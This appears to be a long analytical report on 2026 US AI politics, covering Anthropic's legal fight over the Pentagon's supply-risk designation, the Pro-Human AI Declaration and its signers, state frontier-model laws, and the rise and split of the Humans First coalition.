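Lin concluded that Hegseth and Trump had punished Anthropic for its opinions, which the First Amendment forbids. Some of the government's behaviour supports her. On the morning of 4 March, after Hegseth had signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract, writing "I think we are very close here." In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on the company's newest model, Mythos. A government wouldn't normally consider working with a company it suspected of sabotage, although an official could reasonably think a product valuable and its maker difficult.

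The appeals judges gave the Pentagon much more latitude. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. The majority also rejected the claim of retaliation. At the May hearing, Katsas had worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants", and Judge Neomi Rao had called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. These concerns are good reasons to be careful with any AI model in a war, but weaker reasons to exclude only Anthropic's, since OpenAI's and Google's models are black boxes too.

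The majority had a better argument about who should weigh such risks. When the court refused to suspend the designation in April, it compared "financial harm to a single private company" with judges managing military technology during an active conflict, according to the case history in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Soldiers may die if judges wrongly overrule the Pentagon, whereas Anthropic loses money if they wrongly defer to it. The danger of deferring is that an official can invoke national security to punish almost any supplier. *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a bipartisan group of 17 former officials made this point in October, warning that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors".

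On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case (Reuters, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon’s security risk branding*, 2026). The court hadn't announced a decision by early December. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018, but three cases are not many to base a forecast on.

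Meanwhile, one designation is void and the other remains in force. Lin also blocked the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, so a defence company can use Claude to answer its customers but can't build it into Pentagon systems covered by the remaining designation. Even if Anthropic wins completely, the military might not return to its models soon. The Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok to its portal on 31 August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). It also planned to move all classified work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

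### Who should decide how the military uses AI

Hegseth argues that the president and the American people should decide how their armed forces fight, "not unelected tech executives". Voters can't remove Amodei as they can a president who misuses a weapon. There is also a practical problem, because if forty suppliers each wrote their own list of forbidden uses, an officer planning an operation would have to check forty contracts. Michael said that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had suggested the military could call them in real time to ask for an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but a commander with four minutes until a missile lands doesn't have time to call.

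The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank close to Trump, defends a milder version of this position. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of critical technology that "reserves control over lawful military uses" of it.

Anthropic replies that it knows its product's limits. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude wasn't reliable enough to choose whom to kill. A lorry maker may refuse to certify a lorry for 20 tonnes if its axles break at 15, even if the buyer is an elected government. A system that identified targets correctly 99% of the time would still make 100 mistakes in 10,000 decisions, and some of those mistakes would kill civilians.

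With surveillance, the concern is instead that Claude may be too good at it. Amodei argues that legislators wrote existing law before AI changed what is possible. An agency may be able to lawfully buy the location records of millions of phones from a data broker. Human analysts could study only a few hundred of the owners, which protected everyone else. An AI system could study all of them, so "all lawful uses" may permit something that Congress never considered.

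The two positions conflict less than the insults make it seem. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had plenty of other suppliers, Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch, and Lin agreed that the Pentagon may buy from whomever it likes. If elected officials should decide how the military uses AI, they can end the contract, but that doesn't entitle them to stop a maker of army boots from using Claude to answer its email. The conflict would be harder to resolve if every capable supplier refused, because the government would then have to go without the technology or force someone to provide it, as Hegseth threatened to do under the Defense Production Act.

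### What the Declaration implies

The coalition had met in New Orleans in late January to ratify its text, about a month before Hegseth's ultimatum. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* mentions neither autonomous weapons nor state surveillance. The omission of autonomous weapons is a little surprising, because FLI had campaigned against them for years and Joe Allen remembered the participants agreeing about them.

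The ban on AI control of weapons of mass destruction doesn't cover a small armed drone. "Meaningful Human Control" is broader and requires that people be able to override AI systems. A drone that shows its operator each target and waits ten seconds for a veto might pass. One that keeps flying on its own after the enemy jams its radio link wouldn't, at least on a strict reading. But under the first principle, humans should choose "how and whether to delegate decisions", and a general who sends out such drones has chosen to delegate, so each side could quote the same theme.

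The signers come closer to Anthropic on surveillance. The "Liberty" principle counts against open surveillance that frightens people away from meetings. Its wording applies less clearly to a secret programme, because people who don't know about it won't change their behaviour. The privacy principle would let people see and delete their data, but it has no exception for criminal investigations or espionage. Lawmakers would certainly add one, and most cases would depend on how broad it was.

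The principle "Democratic Authority Over Major Transitions" rejects both corporate and government decree, so Hegseth and Amodei could each cite it with some justification. Hegseth could argue that Trump won an election and that Amodei is the one issuing decrees. Amodei could answer that voters never chose AI surveillance and that Hegseth imposed his "any lawful use" rule by memo. It is also unclear whether the principle covers weapons, since it concerns AI's role in "transforming work, society, and civic life", and a drone on a foreign battlefield doesn't obviously transform any of these in America.

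The most natural reading of the Declaration is that Congress should decide. If Congress banned mass surveillance with AI, the Pentagon could keep its clause about lawful uses and Anthropic would have little left to object to. If it expressly allowed autonomous weapons, the Pentagon's case would be stronger, but the Declaration doesn't oblige a company to sell them. "Capability Honesty" helps Anthropic somewhat because it requires companies to be truthful about their systems' limitations, but a company can meet that duty with a warning and still make the sale.

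Some signers did take Anthropic's side. The American Federation of Teachers supported the company in court, according to Anthropic's appeal brief (2026). Fathom, another organisation on the Declaration's list, joined a brief for Anthropic on 12 March. Omidyar Network, whose chief executive had signed the Declaration as an individual, also supported Anthropic. These groups may have cared more about free speech or the abuse of government power than about drones, and they could have backed Anthropic for those reasons without the Declaration.

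### US AI rules in March 2026

Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law when FLI launched the Declaration. General laws on fraud, discrimination and dangerous products applied to AI, and the Take It Down Act of 2025 dealt with sexual deepfakes. But companies could release frontier models without telling any federal agency how they had tested them. Joe Biden had ordered developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government, but Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office.

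States had begun to fill the gap with their own AI laws, and the White House wanted to stop them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge such laws in court and gave the Commerce Department 90 days to list the most burdensome ones. The order also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that kept those laws. The Commerce Department's deadline fell on 11 March, a week after the Declaration's launch.

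The order couldn't repeal state AI laws. Federal law overrides conflicting state law, which is called preemption, but a president can't create a federal statute by signing an order. Suppose California requires AI companies to publish safety plans. Congress could end that requirement by passing a law that forbids states to impose it. If only the president objects, his lawyers must persuade a judge that the requirement violates existing federal law or the Constitution, and companies have to publish the plans until a judge agrees.

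California and New York had the most important laws on frontier models:

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025 |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Main duty | Publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and follow it | Much the same |
| Reporting a serious incident | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours |
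| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Both laws mainly concern transparency. New York's legislators originally wanted to ban the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated the removal of that ban. The fines are also small for companies of this size. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million in less than half an hour. California had separate laws on companion chatbots and on disclosing what data developers use for training.

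Supporters of preemption say AI companies can't obey fifty different sets of rules. This is a real problem for a start-up that would need a lawyer in every state. It is less of a problem for developers of frontier models, because New York's law closely follows California's and both apply their main duties only to large developers. A company could meet both states' deadlines for most incidents by reporting within 72 hours. The argument would be more persuasive if Congress were offering a national standard to replace the state laws instead of only removing them.

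The coalition saw a gap in AI regulation. The federal government wouldn't regulate frontier AI and was trying to prevent states from doing so, while existing state laws mostly required companies to publish their intentions. In the launch release, Hardin wrote of "a rising backlash to Silicon Valley overreach", a phrase that leaves out the federal government's part in the problem. The Anthropic dispute exposed another gap, which states couldn't fill because they can't tell the Pentagon which weapons to use. Congress hadn't legislated specifically on AI in autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, so the clearest written limits on either were in a supplier's terms of use.

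### Changes by December 2026

Later in March, the White House published the legislative framework that divided the unions, in which it asked Congress to override state laws that place undue burdens on AI. By December, Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law, with or without preemption, and the bills on superintelligence, liability and chatbots for minors had not become law either.

Trump's order did little to deter the states. In September, California enacted Adam's Law for children and new protections for workers. Child safety was the safest subject politically because Trump's order called for a federal law that would not override state child-safety protections. That exemption applied only to his proposal to Congress, so the Justice Department could still sue. Laws on frontier models had no such exemption, and companies were preparing to comply with New York's from 1 January 2027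 without knowing whether Congress or a court would overturn it.

The administration had become more worried about dangerous AI by the autumn, as the White House accord with AI executives shows. But a later president can drop that accord without asking Congress.

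## Humans First and the strain between left and right

The Declaration's demands need votes from both parties, so its signers have to keep working together after signing. Humans First was an attempt to bring conservatives and progressives into one organisation. Joe Allen, who says he signed the Declaration, helped start it. It launched publicly in March 2026, the same month as the Declaration, and by the end of April the two sides had separated.

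### The New York meeting

Allen had been thinking about such a movement since about May 2025, according to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*. He wanted to reach disaffected liberals as well as the Trump supporters who followed him on Steve Bannon's show. That summer he began talks with Oliver Zhang and Dan Hendrycks, who run the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), the nonprofit behind the one-sentence extinction statement of 2023. In January 2026 Zhang and a CAIS colleague incorporated Humans First in California. One of its early job advertisements, *Campaign and Strategy Director*, offers up to $400,000 a year to help lead a "bipartisan social movement" and lists access to leading AI safety researchers among the benefits.

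Amy Kremer, a Tea Party activist, ran the conservative side. She helped organise the rally that preceded the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, but didn't take part in the attack. Alexander McCoy, a former Marine who had helped organise events for Kamala Harris, ran the liberal side. Jeremy Ornstein, another organiser, came from the Sunrise Movement, a climate group opposed to Trump.

Close to 75 people came to the New York meeting at an Upper West Side church, according to NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*. They included engineers at AI companies and neighbours who wondered whether data centres would raise their electricity bills. The organisers were campaigning for politicians to refuse money from 11 AI companies and their largest investors. McCoy said he would rather argue with conservatives about other issues, but "not under the tyranny of Skynet",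 the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films.

The evening was less politically balanced than the organisation. A reporter for Spitfire News thought the audience leaned liberal and noted that all three speakers had a background in left-wing organising. Allen sat in a back corner and didn't speak. The tour had begun in Florida, where the group's state director was a county Republican official and Kremer led a delegation to the speaker of the state House. So even before the split, each audience mostly met people from its own side.

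### Who paid for Humans First

Half an hour into the New York meeting, David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, shared an article on X attacking Humans First, which he called "a censorship power play". The post got more than 21 million views, by X's count. Elon Musk, whose company was racing to build advanced AI, called the article "troubling".

The article was *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, published in The Dossier by the conservative writer Jordan Schachtel. "Astroturf" is a campaign that wealthy backers disguise as a spontaneous popular movement. "EA" stands for effective altruism, whose followers use evidence to decide how to do the most good. Many of them regard advanced AI as a serious danger. Schachtel argued that effective altruists at CAIS had created Humans First to promote AI regulation to conservatives who would never have accepted it from them.

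He was right about the founders. Ornstein told NBC News that CAIS had incubated the group and given it an initial loan, which the group would repay from donations. An organiser also told Spitfire News about CAIS's role. The organisers didn't hide the connection from reporters who asked, but Schachtel complained that the founders' names were missing from the website.

The link between effective altruist donors and Humans First is less direct than some coverage implied. The only funding on record for Humans First is the loan from CAIS, although the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) describes Open Philanthropy as the source of its early funding. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is a grant-maker financed by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It gave CAIS more than $10.5 million between November 2022 and early 2024, according to Transformer; Schachtel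 puts the total at more than $12 million.

Whether Moskovitz's money paid for that loan is partly a matter of definition. Suppose a charity has received $10 million from one donor and $10 million from everyone else, and lends $1 million to a new group. From the same facts, a critic can say that the donor supplied half the loan, and the new group can say that it has never received money from him. It would help to know whether CAIS could have afforded the loan without Coefficient's grants, but Kremer has declined to reveal the amount.

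Kremer told the Examiner that Humans First had "not taken any money" from Moskovitz and that she didn't know who he was. She also said that he hadn't given to CAIS for several years, but the grants Transformer counted continued until about two years before the group was founded. Her claim that Humans First had already separated from CAIS when she joined may be legally correct, but CAIS helped find her. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Transformer that CAIS staff asked him who could lead the conservative side, and that he recommended Kremer. By August Humans First still hadn't repaid the loan, and it didn't answer Transformer's question about other funders.

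Schachtel's claims about motive are weaker. Allen told NBC News, "I have not been head-hunted and stooged," and he had been warning War Room's audience about AI long before Humans First existed. CAIS replied that "the less influence" effective altruism has on AI safety, the better, although it had accepted a large amount of the movement's money. The pledge is also hard to reconcile with the idea that Moskovitz controlled the group, because it asked politicians to refuse money from a list of companies that included Anthropic, in which he had invested.

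A loan from CAIS doesn't make the public's worries artificial either. In July a reporter from Transformer visited a protest against a data centre in Kenilworth, New Jersey, part of a national day of protest organised by Humans First. More than 30 people came despite wildfire smoke and heavy rain, but hardly any knew more about Humans First than its name. Renee Spaziani, who helped organise the protest, learned of Kremer's role in the January 6 rally from a journalist that day. The protesters were plainly sincere, but they would probably have opposed the data centre without Humans First, so their presence doesn't show that the group had built a movement of its own.

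### Money behind the news coverage

Some of the journalism about the coalition has funding ties to FLI or Coefficient. A fellow of the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit to which FLI had given money, wrote *Pro-human AI declaration brings together unlikely group calling for trustworthy tech* for NBC News. NBC said neither FLI nor the centre had any input. Coefficient also funds the centre, according to *A guide to the AI tribes* by Justen, who works there. Transformer disclosed in its article on Kremer that Coefficient is its main funder.

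A donor can affect coverage without influencing any particular article. If a foundation that worries about AI pays for ten more reporters on the subject, the public will read more about AI, including about groups the foundation likes. But there is no sign that the money softened the coverage of Humans First. NBC News covered Schachtel's accusations at length and reported the CAIS loan, and Transformer reported that the loan was unpaid and that Kremer wouldn't disclose its size. Readers who know about the funding can decide how much to discount the other coverage.

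### Why the two sides separated

A month after the New York meeting, Humans First announced that it was now an organisation of "grassroots conservatives committed to fighting for an America First AI policy", with Kremer as its leader. She told the Examiner that the original plan was a great idea in theory but "just wasn't going to work", because left and right use different language and organise differently. She also told Transformer that people in a movement have to trust those they work with, and that her people had wanted Trump as president while the liberals hadn't.

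Her announcement shows what she meant about language. She said that "the same Big Tech billionaires who deplatformed President Trump" and silenced people who questioned the official account of COVID now want unlimited freedom to develop AI. A progressive could want the same limits on those billionaires and still refuse to endorse that sentence. The Declaration avoided this problem by leaving out Trump and COVID, but an organisation that comments on the news every day can't avoid such subjects for long.

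In Transformer's view, the accusations about funding also played a significant part. Trump listened to Sacks and the investor Marc Andreessen, both critics of the group, and he tends to distrust groups that are friendly with Democrats. This is compatible with Kremer's explanation. If conservatives are already suspicious of an organisation with a liberal wing, an article about its liberal donors will do more damage.

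Allen left because of the split. He told Transformer that he was willing to pursue nonpartisanship even if it was a pipe dream.

The liberal side began to form its own organisation, and in May it advertised for a leader at $250,000 to $300,000 a year (Idealist, *Executive Director*, 2026). The advertisement calls Humans First "the conservative arm" and the new group a "left-of-center movement", which suggests that its founders still saw the two as parts of one effort. It says the new group is funded but doesn't name the funders. The group's three demands are to protect freedoms, share AI's benefits and prevent dangerous superintelligence, all of which have close equivalents in the Declaration. McCoy helped with the separation and then left, so by August two of the best-known people from the cross-party version had gone.

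The change of name and leadership didn't satisfy conservative critics. In *Fake MAGA?*, a Daily Wire article, Berrien pointed to the Sunrise and Harris campaigners and called the group's conservative branding false. He treated "nonpartisan" as a retreat from the "America First" label, but the group had used "nonpartisan" first. He had a better point when he cited research by Parker Thayer of the conservative Capital Research Center, which found that Humans First still used Action Network, an organising platform for progressive causes. The group had most likely kept it from its cross-party period. In July, Curtis (2026) made a similar accusation in *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers*, published on the conservative site Townhall.

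Liberals with anti-Trump signs had joined that month's protests, too. Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) reports that the group's spokesman, Chris Barron, replied that Trump's movement had always tried to convert people. A source familiar with the administration told Axios that nobody in Humans First had any "access, visibility, or influence in the White House at all". The source was anonymous and close to an administration that opposes the group, and so had reasons to exaggerate. Still, there was little sign by August that the new label had won over Trump's circle, if that was its purpose.

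### What each side fears from the other

Progressives who object to working with Bannon or Kremer have a practical argument as well as a moral one. Spitfire News pointed out that Republicans would enforce many of the laws the alliance supports. When organisers asked the New York audience whether mass surveillance concerned them, nearly everyone raised a hand. But Humans First was also backing the Florida bill on children's chatbot accounts, which would probably have required adults to prove their age. A liberal who supports the bill to protect children is also trusting Governor Ron DeSantis's officials with the results. Allen dismissed the backlash against age checks as "bullshit".

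Before the Kenilworth protest, some progressives wrote to Spaziani that they feared Humans First also stood for white nationalism, harsh immigration enforcement and attacks on women's rights. Spaziani, who says she is neither left nor right, went ahead because she cared about the data centre.

Schachtel made nearly the same objection from the right. He predicted that institutions with "no meaningful conservative or even libertarian representation" would be in charge of the safety standards and would use "safety" as an excuse to control what AI may say. He didn't cite any Humans First proposal to restrict political speech, but a regulator that can refuse to approve a model could pressure its maker over the model's answers about elections or abortion, whichever party was in office. Both sides are therefore worried about who will run the regulator. The Declaration calls for independent oversight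 but doesn't explain how the overseers would be appointed.

Free-market conservatives dislike Kremer's politics as well. In May, Nathan Leamer, who helps run the advocacy arm of an industry-backed political fund, compared her to a leader of the storming of the Bastille.

Not all progressives want to avoid the conservative campaign. In *The Critics are Right*, Bracy writes that the most compelling argument she has heard for regulating AI came from Bannon. She thinks the left talks too much about economic structures and too little about what it means to be human when machines can imitate people. If she's right, progressives could learn from the campaign without joining it.

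### Together and apart since March

In April FLI's head of communications, Ben Cumming, still described a united front, telling The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that AI was the only issue on which Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Bernie Sanders were "fighting for the same thing". The newspaper added that the AI safety movement's new allies didn't necessarily share its most extreme fears. Over the following months, signers from left and right mostly campaigned separately.

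| Campaign | Declaration signers from the right | Declaration signers from the left | FLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter to Congress on workers, spring | No conservative organisations | AFT, AFL-CIO Tech Institute | Signed |
| Letter to Trump on testing AI, May | Bannon, Michael Toscano | None reported | One of its people signed |
| National walkout to "freeze AI", October | None among the listed partners | Public Citizen | Not a listed partner |

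Humans First organised the letter to Trump, which more than 60 of his allies signed. Gizmodo's *Steve Bannon Petitions Trump to Review New AI Models Before Their Release* notes that many of them were pastors. The signers wanted mandatory testing and government approval of dangerous frontier models before release, according to Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026). This demand is close to the Declaration's principle of independent oversight, though the Declaration would require the review before development begins. A progressive who signed the Declaration could have supported the demand itself.

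The two letters differed in tone, however. The conservatives praised Trump's "strong, principled, and pragmatic leadership" in the same spring that the unions' letter attacked his administration. It would be hard for anyone to sign both sincerely. FLI came close, since it signed the unions' letter and Jason Van Beek of FLI signed the one to Trump, as The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* reported. Toscano also signed the letter to Trump. FLI could therefore still work with both sides, even when they weren't working with each other.

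The left and right moved further apart before the midterm elections. On 7 October, progressive groups warned candidates that they would face "active, mobilized opposition" unless they committed to safety rules (Gold, 2026, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*). Nine days later, Humans First published its own platform, which included export controls and visa restrictions (Gold, 2026, *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*). Many progressives would find visa restrictions difficult to accept, and the Declaration doesn't mention them. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, set for 20 October, listed mostly progressive partners, such as the Women's March and the Sunrise Movement.

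*The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) lists one signer, the AFT, among the backers of Guardrails Alliance, a political fund that tried to defeat four Republicans and one Democrat in the general election. The union may have chosen them purely for their positions on AI, but a conservative signer who wanted a Republican Congress would hardly see this as help from an ally.

Left and right had more success together on data centres, which none of the 33 principles mentions. Gage reports that voters opposed the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states in November. This is good evidence that people in both parties can want the same result, but weaker evidence that they can run a campaign together, because a conservative who wants to save farmland and a progressive who worries about emissions can both vote against a data centre without working together.

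Rules for frontier models are harder because both sides have to agree on one text in Congress. Some legislators are starting with narrower subjects. In August, Axios reported that Greg Casar, co-author of the superintelligence bill, was looking for common ground with libertarians on the right over companies that sell Americans' personal data. The two groups had already worked together against surveillance, so their cooperation didn't depend on a new movement.

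## Signatures, campaigns and political influence by December 2026

Signers from the left and right mostly campaigned separately, while FLI kept collecting signatures for the Declaration and spent money promoting its message. Nearly all the growth in the number of signatory organisations came in the first six weeks.

### Who signed after the launch

More than 40 organisations backed the Declaration on 4 March. About a week later the total had passed 200, according to *Pro-Human AI Declaration Unites Steve Bannon and Susan Rice Against AI Monopolies*, an article on the website AI Productivity. The Future of Life Institute's list had about 310 entries on 19 April. By 17 July the totals were 313 organisations and 908 individuals, and the website of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* showed the same figures in December.

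It's more likely that FLI stopped adding names to the page than that people lost interest. The sign-up form was still open, and campaigners were asking the public for support. Even one new signature a week would have increased the number of individuals by about 20 between July and December. If FLI did stop adding names, the totals can't show how much support the Declaration gained or lost after the summer.

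The 313 organisations range from the American Federation of Teachers, which has 1.8 million members, to many small companies and one-person businesses. The April list also includes the Arizona Green Party, a Norwegian secondary school, a German network that studies extraterrestrial intelligence, one entry named "Self" and two named "Humanity".

More than a dozen of the April entries were repeats, so the number of separate organisations was probably below 300. Some may not have known they had signed. The Federal University of Rio Grande do Sul, in Brazil, is listed twice, and several of its students and professors signed as individuals. They probably entered the university's name, since a public university is unlikely to have taken a position on prison for American executives. A lawmaker who wanted to know how much pressure to expect would learn more from the ten largest organisations than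 from the total.

A few established groups joined after April, including the women's rights group UltraViolet, the Center for Countering Digital Hate and Ekō, which campaigns against large corporations. But FLI's 2025 Statement on Superintelligence has almost 150 times as many individual signatures as the Declaration.

### Mustafa Suleyman's signature

The most surprising late signer is Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division and is now fourth on the list of individuals. He wasn't on the April list but had probably signed by 17 July, because the number of individuals listed hasn't changed since then.

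FLI kept the large AI companies out of the drafting, but their employees could sign afterwards. By April, a research engineer at Google DeepMind and two software engineers at Meta had signed. Microsoft's Suleyman is far more senior than they are and is in charge of work that the Declaration would prohibit. *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for 'superintelligence'* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that Microsoft's deal with OpenAI had previously limited what he could do there.

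FLI's website gives no reason for his signature. His earlier remarks suggest that he agrees with much of the preamble, in which FLI attacks people who want to replace humanity. In an interview quoted by Windows Central, he said that superintelligence shouldn't be about "replacing or threatening our species" and that it was "crazy to have to actually declare that".

The ban is harder to reconcile with Suleyman's job. In December 2025 he promised that Microsoft would stop developing any system with "the potential to run away from us", according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Pledges to Create ‘Human Aligned’ Super Intelligence* (2025). That promise lets Microsoft continue until it sees a danger, whereas the Declaration bars anyone from starting until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence is safe and the public supports it. Suleyman may think the ban doesn't cover the superintelligence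 he wants, one "aligned with human interests", since the Declaration doesn't define the word. Or he may have agreed with the Declaration's general aims and ignored the ban. Either way, his signature is poor evidence that Microsoft will change its plans.

### Advertisements and the petition for a million names

FLI launched an advertising campaign called Protect What's Human on 9 February, before it released the Declaration, to push for federal and state AI safety rules. In the press release of 4 March, Hardin wrote that the campaign would spend up to $8 million and was already running in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. If FLI spent the full amount, the campaign would cost more than all its media and outreach work in 2025.

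All five states elected a senator in November, and in four of them the sitting senator was retiring. FLI presumably chose them for that reason, because a new candidate may not yet have settled views on AI. But the five states have about 30 million residents, so $8 million comes to roughly 26 cents per resident. Candidates and their backers can spend more than $100 million on a single close Senate race. To find out whether the advertisements changed any minds, FLI would have to compare opinion in these states with opinion in similar ones, before and after the campaign.

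Ekō, which runs the main petition, wants to collect a million signatures and deliver them to policymakers and company executives. It says a million would make this "the largest public campaign on AI in history" (Ekō, 2026). Ekō doesn't display a running total, but on 11 November it was still asking for help to reach a million on its page *Pro Human Declaration*. Campaigners close to a target usually publicise it, so the petition was probably well short. The target is also more than seven times the number of signatures on the 2025 statement, which Prince Harry supported. A similar Change.org petition, *Sign If You Agree*, started in August, but an early copy of the page seems to show only two signatures.

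Ekō's language is much angrier than the Declaration's. Its petition page, also titled *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, accuses "billionaires like Elon Musk and Sam Altman" of using the world as a laboratory and blames AI for higher energy and healthcare bills. Elsewhere, Ekō claims that tech billionaires are "infiltrating the highest levels of government". The Declaration attacks nobody by name and complains only of "unaccountable institutions and their machines". FLI's leaders are sometimes less restrained. In Hardin's press release, Anthony Aguirre warned of power concentrating in "a handful of billionaires and their machines".

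Anger may well bring in more signatures from Ekō's supporters, but it could put off people the Declaration was written to attract. Richard Branson, who signed the Declaration, is a billionaire, and a conservative who admires Musk might agree with every principle about children and still refuse to sign Ekō's version. Ekō may have noticed the problem. Its second campaign site, *Stop the Race to Replace Humans*, opens with the same attack on Musk and Altman, but another page on that site, *Say No To Reckless AI*, doesn't mention them and reprints the Declaration's preamble and first theme almost without comment. Ekō is presumably testing several versions to see which works best.

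Even a million signatures would be hard to interpret, because on most of these pages people endorse five short headings, such as "Keep Humans in Charge", and have to follow a link to read the principles. A mother who signs because of her son's chatbot may not know that she has also endorsed a ban on superintelligence. FLI's opinion poll is much smaller, but it is a better guide to what people think of any one principle because FLI asked about each separately.

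### The Pro-Human AI Coalition and the Assembly

FLI has also tried to turn the Declaration's "better path" into something more positive than a list of prohibitions. It published *A Pro-Human Path for AI*, which Ekō recommends for further reading, and Aguirre helped found the Pro-Human AI Coalition, which has more than 50 member organisations on four continents. The coalition's chief executive, Tomicah Tillemann, signed the Declaration as president of the Project Liberty Institute and can now work on the provisions that the institute thought needed elaboration.

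The Coalition has five programmes:

- coordinating policy work at state, federal and international level
- designing AI systems that are "safe, open, and fair"
- helping countries other than the United States and China to work together
- finding out which messages persuade worried people to act
- creating demand for better AI products

Designing AI and working with other countries both go beyond the Declaration's principles. People who dislike current chatbots will probably keep using them until somebody offers a better one. But building a chatbot that can compete with Google's would cost far more than a petition, and a coalition of nonprofits would need a very rich donor or paying customers to fund it.

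The Coalition's leadership also looks quite different from the group that met in New Orleans. Its steering committee consists of FLI, Project Liberty, the Omidyar Network, Ergo Impact and Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. It includes no union, church or parents' group. The wider membership includes policy organisations such as the Atlantic Council and Aspen Digital, which know more about drafting regulation than most clergy do but don't have 1.8 million members they can ask to call their senators.

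The Future of Life Institute (FLI) returned to politics with the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington, to which it devoted its 1 October newsletter, "What do Bernie and Bannon agree on?" FLI's one-line summary calls the Assembly a "historic gathering", but as the organiser, FLI is likely to judge the event favourably. The Assembly's importance depends on whether anyone in Congress acted differently afterwards.

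The Assembly, the Coalition and the Path all share the word "pro-human" with the Declaration. FLI created or helped create all of them, so the word's spread is better evidence of FLI's own efforts than of other people adopting its ideas.

### How the press and critics received it

Journalists focused mostly on the names. The headline on Nguyen's article in The Verge called the coalition "the AI political resistance". Attack of the Fanboy, a gaming site, called the names "striking" and stressed that these people "normally disagree on almost everything". The AI Productivity article called the list "a deliberate exercise in political bridge-building", a fair description given how carefully FLI chose its guests.

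This interest brought the Declaration readers who would not otherwise have read a policy document, but some of them got only a rough idea of its contents. The same article said the signers wanted criminal penalties for executives "whose systems cause harm", which is much broader than the Declaration's actual principle.

The best-known attacks were aimed more at the people promoting the principles than at the principles. Officials who complained of "doomerism" were talking about FLI, and Jordan Schachtel's article was about who paid for Humans First. Axios reports a different objection from some people who also distrust the AI companies. They regard doomerism as "another form of hype for the AI industry" and would prefer to concentrate on AI's effects on ordinary life. They have a point, since saying that a product might end the world makes it sound powerful, which can make the company look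 like a good investment. But the objection applies more to the 2025 statement, which was only about superintelligence. A critic who cares about children, personal data or monopolies could support most of the Declaration without believing in a catastrophe.

### Evidence that lawmakers used the Declaration

If a lawmaker cited the Declaration as a reason for a bill, that would be strong evidence that it had influenced them. A bill that copied distinctive wording from the Declaration would be nearly as strong evidence. A policy that only agrees with the Declaration is weak evidence, because people can want to stop chatbots from flirting with children without having read it.

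No prominent case of a lawmaker citing the Declaration had emerged by December 2026, though someone may have quoted it in a state legislative hearing without attracting notice. Few elected politicians had signed it by April. No sitting member of Congress had signed by then, and the only former member was Jeff Denham, a California Republican who left the House in 2019. A Burbank city councillor and a candidate for the Florida House had also signed. Members of Congress have good reason to be cautious, because an opponent could use the least popular of the 33 principles in an advertisement.

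Wording copied from the declaration should be easy to recognise. Its most distinctive phrase is probably the condition that scientists must agree superintelligence "can be done safely and controllably". The 2025 statement has "will" instead of "can", so that one word could help to identify a bill's source. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act contains no such condition, and Scott Bessent's phrase "liability shield" is too common to count as evidence of copying.

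Policies that agree with the Declaration are much easier to find. FLI's own newsletter summaries mention that Donald Trump endorsed an AI "kill switch" in the spring, that Florida opened the first criminal investigation of an AI company, and that Illinois passed what FLI considers the country's strongest AI safety bill. The difficulty is that somebody was usually working on the same idea before March 2026:

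| Policy in 2026 | Related principle | Earlier step |
|---|---|---|
| Tennessee's law against AI personhood, April | No AI Personhood | Sponsors filed the bill in February 2025 |
| Committee vote for the GUARD Act, April | Child Protection | Senators introduced the bill in October 2025 |
| Trump's support for a "kill switch", spring | Off-Switch | California legislators passed a shutdown requirement in 2024, which the governor vetoed |
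| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September | No Superintelligence Race | FLI published its Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025 |
| Adam's Law in California, September | Child Protection | The governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2025 |

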